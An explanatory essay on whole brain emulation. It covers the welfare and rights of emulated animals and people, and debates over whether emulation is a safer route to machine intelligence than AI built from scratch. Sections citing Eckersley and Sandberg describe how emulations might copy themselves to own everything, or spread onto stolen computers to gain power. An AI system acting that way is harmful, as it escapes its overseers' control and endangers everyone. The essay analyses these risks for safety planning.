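Removing pain from an emulation is harder than Ars Technica suggests when it reasons that anyone able to create a digital brain capable of suffering should know enough to bypass its pain centres. Emulation is attractive because it copies a brain without anyone having to understand how the whole thing works, so the programmers might not know which activity constitutes pain. They could silence the pain-sensing neurons in the simulated body, which are comparatively well understood. That would stop a pinch from hurting, but it wouldn't prevent fear, hunger or distress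 that begins in the brain. It would also make the emulation useless for testing painkillers, and less accurate wherever pain affects the result.

Preventing pain is only part of looking after an animal. In a 2013 talk, reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg argued that scientists should ensure that their subjects have a good quality of life. If a virtual world turned out to be too boring for them, the laboratory would have to improve it.

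Death is harder to judge. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and irreversibly ends experience and identity. Backups separate these harms. Suppose a technician saves an emulated mouse on Monday, deletes it painlessly on Friday and restores Monday's file. The mouse loses four days of memories, which Sandberg called a "partial death" and thought less bad than an ordinary one. But if an experiment on Friday was painful, restoring the file doesn't undo the pain. If a laboratory repeated that experiment 1,000 times from the same file, the suffering would occur 1,000 times, even though no mouse would remember more than one run.

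Emulations could eventually replace many experiments on living animals. But Sandberg pointed out in the 2013 talk that researchers would probably have to experiment on living animals first to make the simulations accurate. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether laboratories stop using living animals afterwards. If they use emulations to run additional experiments instead of replacing those on animals, the animals that died to build the models will have saved few others.

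### Emulated people

Making a human emulation would probably destroy the original brain, which Live Science compares to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A volunteer could consent to that risk, but it is less clear that she could consent on behalf of whoever wakes up, especially if the scan is flawed. Sandberg said that researchers would have a duty to care for a brain-damaged emulation and might not be allowed to switch it off. According to Gizmodo, he also warned that an emulation might have full rights but a life not worth living, or be unable to say what it wanted. Researchers could store its file until someone can repair the damage, but if that never happens, the indefinite pause would differ little from death.

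Even a healthy emulation would be unusually vulnerable. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Sandberg's observation that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter an emulated person's mind, or copy it without leaving a trace. Sandberg proposes strict privacy protection and legal protection or ownership of the hardware, "since it is in a sense their physical bodies". Encryption and tamper-resistant chips might help.

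Attempts to make an emulation safe or obedient can also conflict with treating it ethically. Rewriting a person's goals, deceiving her to see how she behaves, and killing her if she fails the test would all be serious wrongs. If an emulation deserves similar consideration, doing these things to it would be seriously wrong too.

Whoever controls the computer running an emulation controls how fast it lives. Ars Technica mentions speeds a million times faster than a biological brain. At that rate, an emulation left alone for a weekend would live through nearly 5,500 years. At a thousandth of normal speed, it would experience one day while its friends aged almost three years. Sandberg therefore raised the question of "time-rate rights", such as a right to run in real time to take part in ordinary society.

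Copying people causes problems for laws that assume each person has one body. Sandberg asked Live Science readers to consider a contract whose signatory has since become two people. Are both bound by it? Are both married to the original's spouse, and guilty of a crime the original committed? Both copies remember the same past equally well, so memory can't settle which is the real signatory. Every simple rule for voting and property also has a drawback. Giving each copy a full vote would let a rich candidate manufacture supporters, while making copies share one vote would give each less say than any other citizen, even though they may have lived separately for decades. Sandberg raised these problems without claiming to solve them.

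He also left open whether an emulated person may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if a backup will replace her. The volunteer remembers agreeing, which makes this better than experimenting on an unwilling copy. But the volunteer, not the person restored from the backup, feels the pain, and she needs to be able to change her mind halfway through.

### Protecting people who can't leave

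Chomanski thinks the central problem is vulnerability, which remains even if laboratories prevent gratuitous suffering. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which B is vulnerable to A if B needs something to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. Small children are vulnerable in this way until they grow up, but an emulation with an adult's mind might remain so for as long as it exists.

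Chomanski tests whether creating such a being is wrong by imagining a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a decent human life. In return, the child will carry an implant that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everybody reliably acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. The real world falls between these, so he concludes that whether creating emulations is permissible depends on what institutions can stop their owners from doing.

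He doubts that Sandberg's safeguards would be enough, because the officials who enforce them would be as fallible as the people they supervise. He has similar doubts about licences for creators, which special interests could capture, and about research ethics boards, whose effectiveness nobody has established. He prefers competition, in which emulated people could earn money, pay rival agencies to protect them, and change agencies or even citizenship if they were treated badly.

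This arrangement relies on emulations being able to leave, and software leaves a computer only by being copied elsewhere and deleted from the original machine. A bad host could keep the old file and run it in secret. The emulation that escaped would be safe, but an identical person would remain with the host and have no way to call for help. Competition might still improve conditions for known emulations, but it can't replace inspection of the hardware.

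Emulated animals can't sign contracts. Extending animal welfare law to them would have limits, since Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. The principle of analogy has a similar weakness, because treating an emulation like the original animal carries over whatever is wrong with how people treat that animal. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages. That would reward people for finding abuse but also give them a financial interest in its happening, which he hopes liability insurers could restrain.

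### Whether to build them at all

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger opposes creating conscious software. In a 2003 passage that Gizmodo reproduces, he imagines scientists asking for money to engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits in order to study their development. Any ethics committee would refuse. He argues that the first conscious machines would be like those infants, because they would have many deficits, experience them, and have no representatives on the committee.

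Sandberg's principle covers how to treat an emulation that exists, whereas Metzinger objects to making one. For human emulations, though, the principle also gives a reason not to make one yet. If a damaged human emulation could have the same mental properties as a brain-damaged person, then a project that expects its first attempts to fail is planning to create brain-damaged people. By analogy, no committee should approve it until animal work has made failure unlikely. The same reasoning is more permissive for animals, because laboratories already breed animals with neurological disorders when regulators think the research is valuable enough. Metzinger could reply that emulation might multiply the suffering far beyond anything in today's laboratories. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend avoiding AIs whose moral status is unclear, which seems to rule out animal emulations, because Sandberg himself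 considers their status unclear.

The case for a ban is strongest if nobody can tell when software is suffering. Sandberg thought that people would eventually learn something by asking a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain. He told Live Science that reasoning alone would not resolve the question and that "we have to build these systems." But an accurate copy of a person who says she is conscious will say the same whether or not it is conscious, so its answer would mostly confirm that the copying had worked.

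David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument offers another approach. In it, surgeons give a woman a silicon circuit that does exactly what one of her brain circuits does, with a switch between them. If silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch would change how the world looked to her, but she would never notice, because everything that controls her judgements and speech would stay the same. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience depends on how a system functions, whatever its material. If he is right, a laboratory could learn which patterns of activity accompany suffering in living mice, watch for them in emulated mice, and stop any run in which they appeared. Emulation suits this strategy better than other kinds of AI because there is an original to compare with. Someone who thinks biology matters to experience will answer that the woman's failure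 to notice follows from how the thought experiment is set up, so it proves nothing.

### Crude models and simulated flies

The principle is hardest to apply to models that are only partly like a brain. One such model, a simulated infant called CyberChild, worried Sandberg. Cotterill's *CyberChild* describes a model based on the known circuitry of the mammalian nervous system, with hearing, touch, and muscles for vocalising, feeding and bladder control. He built it to search for the brain processes that accompany consciousness. It had only about 21 neurons in each brain region, while Spaun, a problem-solving model from the University of Waterloo, had 2.5 million in total. Sandberg still thought CyberChild was in a sense more meaningful as an organism, because its many regions formed a complex network and Spaun barely had a body.

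Strictly, the principle doesn't cover CyberChild, which copies no particular brain. Comparing a network of that size with a human infant would be absurd, and no simpler animal obviously corresponds to it. For such models, Sandberg offered only the general advice to keep an open mind, gather information, and avoid actions that people might later regret.

This became a public question in September 2026, after the release of the male fly connectome. Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) traces the craze to Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, who connected a model based on the connectome to Minecraft on 5 September. Other people made simulated flies park cars, slice kebabs and publish LinkedIn posts. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) joked that "there are worse games to be trapped in". Mineault reports that the pranks made some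 people uneasy and that one Reddit user called them torture. None of the stunts that he or Huxiu lists was designed to stimulate a fly's pain pathways, so "torture" mostly describes how the videos looked to viewers.

Mineault states that the virtual flies are not conscious. The gaps he found between these models and a real fly's brain don't prove that, but Sandberg's principle allows for this kind of countervailing evidence. Some demonstrations are even less like a working brain. *FlyJack*, a web page on which a fly plays blackjack, encodes the cards as smells and feeds them to a model of 138,639 neurons. A separate trained formula then turns the neurons' activity into a decision. Its maker explains that each decision replays one of five stored simulation runs and that the leg gestures are scripted. No brain model runs while a visitor plays. If the model could suffer, which is very unlikely,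 it would have done so when the maker first computed the runs.

Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, also thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want the experiments to stop, yet he has a nagging feeling that something is wrong. Kant's view offers one way to explain this feeling, since people can object to how someone treats a thing that looks like an animal without believing that it can be hurt.

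The analogy would give even a faithful fly emulation little legal protection, because strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates, as Ars Technica notes. The larval zebrafish, the other early candidate on Schons's timeline, is a vertebrate, so it may be the first emulated animal for which following Sandberg's principle would change what a laboratory is allowed to do.

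## Was emulation a safer route to machine intelligence than AI built from scratch?

In the early 2010s nobody could say when de novo AI (AI that people design or train rather than copy from a particular brain) would reach human level, or what goals it would have. Emulation looked more predictable because it needed better scans, better models of neurons and faster computers, but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough", as Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). A faithful copy of a decent person would also start with that person's values. Sandberg and his colleagues at FHI therefore asked whether emulation might be a safer route to machine intelligence.

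Expert opinion was split on whether emulation or AI built from scratch would come first. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported a poll of people at an FHI conference that January. Of the 32 who answered about the likely route, 8 chose emulation, 12 AI substantially inspired by biology and 12 completely artificial AI, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2050. Asked for a milestone that would mean it was at most five years away, several people named an emulated mammal, such as a monkey.

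The respondents were a small, self-selected group, and a later survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller found that opinion varied greatly between groups. It asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and people could pick several. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence picked emulation, compared with 0% of those from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors.

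### Why late AI could be sudden

Sandberg's case for emulation began with timing. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the argument that cheap, brain-scale computers would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. In a blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg accepted that the computers would probably come but doubted the software would follow so quickly. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. If progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, extra staff won't help much. Sandberg thought 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

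If the software arrives early, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and they can run more copies only as hardware improves. If it arrives late, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, creating a hardware overhang. On the Roadmap's two price trends, if the software arrives 20 years after a project could first have afforded to run it, the same budget would run about 1,300 to 250,000 copies. Those copies could immediately start work on better AI. Society would have little warning, and competing developers would be tempted to neglect safety to be first.

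Sandberg suggested that if AI seemed stuck for lack of ideas, people could try to bring emulation forward by working harder on scanning and neuroscience. He noted that this could fail if the neuroscience got stuck, because emulation would then build up a hardware overhang of its own.

Shulman and Sandberg's argument about AI depends on the assumption that a project needs roughly as much computing power to run its first human-level system as to create it. But AI developers now train a model on a very large cluster and can then run each copy on a small part of it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on emulation's hardware costs, estimates that the 20,000 H100 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Developers can therefore run many copies of even an early AI as soon as it is trained. Emulation has no equivalent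 training run, so their reasoning now fits emulation better than AI.

### What could go wrong with human minds

Peter Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), he explained why human values would not be enough to make emulations safe. Some humans are sociopaths, and one might gain power through emulation. Rival groups of emulations might also fear one another and have reason to attack first.

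Selection among emulations could cause harm even without violence. If some emulations copied themselves as often as they could, their copies might end up owning everything. Competition might also favour emulations that were unusually aggressive or did nothing but work. Eckersley thought emulation would also remove a familiar limit on power. A billionaire who manages people badly will struggle to build an effective organisation. An emulation could fill one with copies that share its goals, so 1,000 times the resources might give it 1,000 times the capacity.

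In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research happens. They thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Their second prediction, which they called weaker and more dependent on the scenario, was that emulation might also be safer if researchers scanned brains before fully understanding them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. If the scans came from many different people, presumably no single person would get a long head start.

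They also thought much would depend on computer security. If computer owners can protect their machines, an ambitious emulation has to buy or rent the computing time it needs. If computing time is easy to steal, the emulation can spread to other people's machines, and its rivals have a reason to do so first. Eckersley and Sandberg expected emulation to destabilise international politics in that case.

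Eckersley and Sandberg argued that whether emulation research should be open also depends on computer security. Publishing the methods and software would make emulation safer if computers are secure, but could make it more dangerous if they are hopelessly insecure, because anyone able to steal enough processors could use the software. They found some reasons to expect that security was achievable, so they tentatively recommended open science and free software.

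### Scanning first or finishing early

Sandberg's Monte Carlo model shows a conflict between the two pieces of advice about timing. If researchers can scan brains long before they understand them, neuroscience becomes the limiting technology. Many scans may already exist when the breakthrough comes, but the change could be sudden, with an overshoot in the billions in extreme cases. A thousand different people starting at human speed might keep one another in check. It is much harder to be confident about billions of copies, or about a few people running thousands of times faster than everyone else.

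A comment in the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* discussion compares emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people could get steadily better at picking locks but still have no nanotechnology until they got the door open.

The transition to emulation is smoothest when hardware is the last required technology to be ready, because this avoids a hardware overhang and gives plenty of warning. That requires researchers to finish both the scanning and the neuroscience early. Scanning first is therefore good advice only if the neuroscience follows soon afterwards, and the main barrier is now the lack of experimental data for that neuroscience. Faster neuroscience might also help people build AI.

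### Neuromorphic AI and a second transition

In his Conversation article, Bostrom predicted that efforts to emulate a brain would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they succeeded. Neuromorphic AI borrows working principles from the brain without copying any one brain. An engineer who discovered how the cortex learns could use the method in a machine and leave out the circuits behind affection or guilt. The machine would then have some of a brain's abilities without the human motives that made emulation attractive. Bostrom also expected crude emulations to come before faithful ones, and their minds would be distorted and only roughly human.

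In his 2010 post, Sandberg had been less worried about this. He thought that if a lack of insights was holding AI back, brain research might supply them while computers were still slow, and that an early AI limited by its hardware would be relatively good news. Bostrom's concern is stronger today because training has made an early arrival less likely to be a gradual one.

*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, from the emulation group Carboncopies, describes a discussion in which Sandberg and Randal Koene, the group's leader, concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. A team that copies a brain part by part doesn't necessarily need to understand the brain's algorithms. The same assumption makes emulation seem feasible, but it is weakest for learning. An emulation needs correct rules for how synapses change with experience, and AI developers would want those rules most.

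Bostrom's other objection in *Superintelligence* is that people or emulations would probably still build AI from scratch after emulation arrived, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and the arrival of emulation carries 10%. Emulation would then have to reduce the later risk from AI to about 22% for the two routes to be equally risky.

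In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon agreed that a world of emulations would not be stable, but argued that emulations might still help to build safe AI. For example, copies of careful researchers could work on the problem. But the same technology could copy careless researchers, so the benefit depends on who controls the first emulations.

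### Trying to speed emulation up

Differential technology development means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. By 2023 many people expected human-level AI much sooner than before, and some wondered whether emulation could be accelerated enough to compete. That May, Sandberg and Allison Duettmann, head of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss it. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) states that the strategy would require that AI not arrive extremely soon, that a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and that the acceleration not create other risks or ethical problems. Past discussions had also raised the concern that the neuroscience involved would advance AI without making it safer, but had reached no consensus.

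The speakers disagreed about how much faster emulation could progress. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years and proposed that a complete scan could take under a year and cost less than $100 million. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, objected that earlier talks had ignored glial cells, the brain cells that are not neurons. Nobody has adequate models of what glia compute. Sandberg called his talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" He was optimistic about collaboration between fields but cautious about the difficulties.

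David Dalrymple of Oxford planned around a ten-year AI timeline. He suggested expanding brain tissue so that light microscopes could resolve it, and using fluorescent antibodies to show which receptors each synapse has. Sandberg later took part in a written dialogue about the plan, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, whose organiser thought the idea would be "huge if true". Some of the methods have since improved. Schons reports that the research non-profit E11 Bio has developed protein barcodes that make each neuron light up in a distinct colour, which makes it much easier to trace.

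Lack of money was a more immediate problem for emulation. The workshop's participants voted for the most promising projects, and the three winners received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, while AI companies were soon spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Too late and too expensive

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder says he thinks emulation has almost no chance of arriving first. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. In Sandberg's model, only 2.4% of the scenarios where emulation eventually succeeds reach it before 2040. Nobody has emulated a fly, while AI agents already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

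If AGI comes first, emulations could help with what comes next only if AGI can build them quickly enough. djbinder estimates that this would take at least about a year, because much of the work is physical. Researchers would have to grow neurons and measure how they change (3 to 12 months), scan and test at least one mouse (2 to 4 months), and prepare and scan a human brain (2 to 4 months). Six months is possible only if nearly everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion.

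Those emulations would be poor value. By djbinder's central estimate, running one would cost $40,000 an hour, and it could think at most about five times as fast as a person. The equivalent of an hour of human thought would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times what a senior professional charges. Emulations will get cheaper to run, but so will AI.

He also questions whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Small chemical changes, such as those caused by antidepressants or lack of sleep, can alter a person's mood, memory and judgement, so a slightly inaccurate emulation might behave like someone who was drunk or insane. This is a serious problem for the original safety case, which relied on an accurate copy. Developers can also inspect and test an AI model far more thoroughly than anyone has tested a human. Neither point shows that AI is safe, though, and an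 accurate emulation would still have motives that people understand from long experience.

djbinder sees one situation in which emulation could matter a great deal: governments halt AI development worldwide, and the halt lasts long enough for someone to finish an emulation. He gives a 1% chance that the world is in this situation and that emulations would be useful in it. He assumes that having them in time would then cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by about nine days, which he thinks has a 0.3% chance of making the difference. Multiplying the three numbers gives a reduction in risk of three in a million. Each input is a guess, but the result would have to be badly wrong before emulation looked like a good way to spend money on AI safety.

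### Does emulation research speed up AI?

A second forum post from 2026, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, is more hostile to the research but more favourable to emulation itself. It argues that a true human emulation could be enormously valuable, because it might improve its own intelligence and help to protect humanity from dangerous AI. But researchers would first have to produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a neuron learns or a simulated piece of cortex, and AI companies could use these long before anyone had emulated a complete human mind. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, and a typical project will end up in that range.

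Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data makes this worse, because it is easier to train a component that works than one that works the way the human original does. A patched emulation might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then drift from the original as its artificial learning rules took over. It would be more capable than the unpatched version but less human, and it would show AI developers how to do the same. The author doubts that secrecy could solve the problem, because so large a project would probably leak.

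djbinder considers the effect on AI negligible. He lists the main advances in deep learning and finds that neuroscience directly inspired only early ones, such as the basic idea of a neural network. From this he guesses that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress. An extra $100 million would equal about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so the investment would bring AI forward by less than a day. His high estimate is four days.

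The other post argues that neuroscience has given AI little because brains are hard to study and researchers haven't got very far, so its past contribution is a poor guide to what would happen if an emulation project began to succeed. That is a good objection to extrapolating from history, but djbinder is also assessing one modest grant, while the other post considers a project that comes close to a working human mind. A small grant could have almost no effect on AI even if a nearly successful project would have a very large one.

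The risk may also vary between kinds of emulation research. In the discussion below the post, one commenter agrees that a project aimed at full human emulation would probably be harmful but defends mapping whole brains. He believes that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would want and could study in small samples without a whole-brain map. He attributes innate drives such as compassion to a few thousand small and varied groups of neurons elsewhere. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so studying them all would take centuries at that rate. A whole-brain map would show which groups to study first, and the results might help people give AI better motives.

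The post's author isn't sure whether mapping alone would advance AI. But he thinks that people who accept a little AI progress in exchange for safety have a poor record, and that funders have been bad at telling which projects are worth it. Eckersley and Sandberg thought it might be best to do scanning first. If the commenter is right, scanning is also the part of emulation research least likely to speed up AI.
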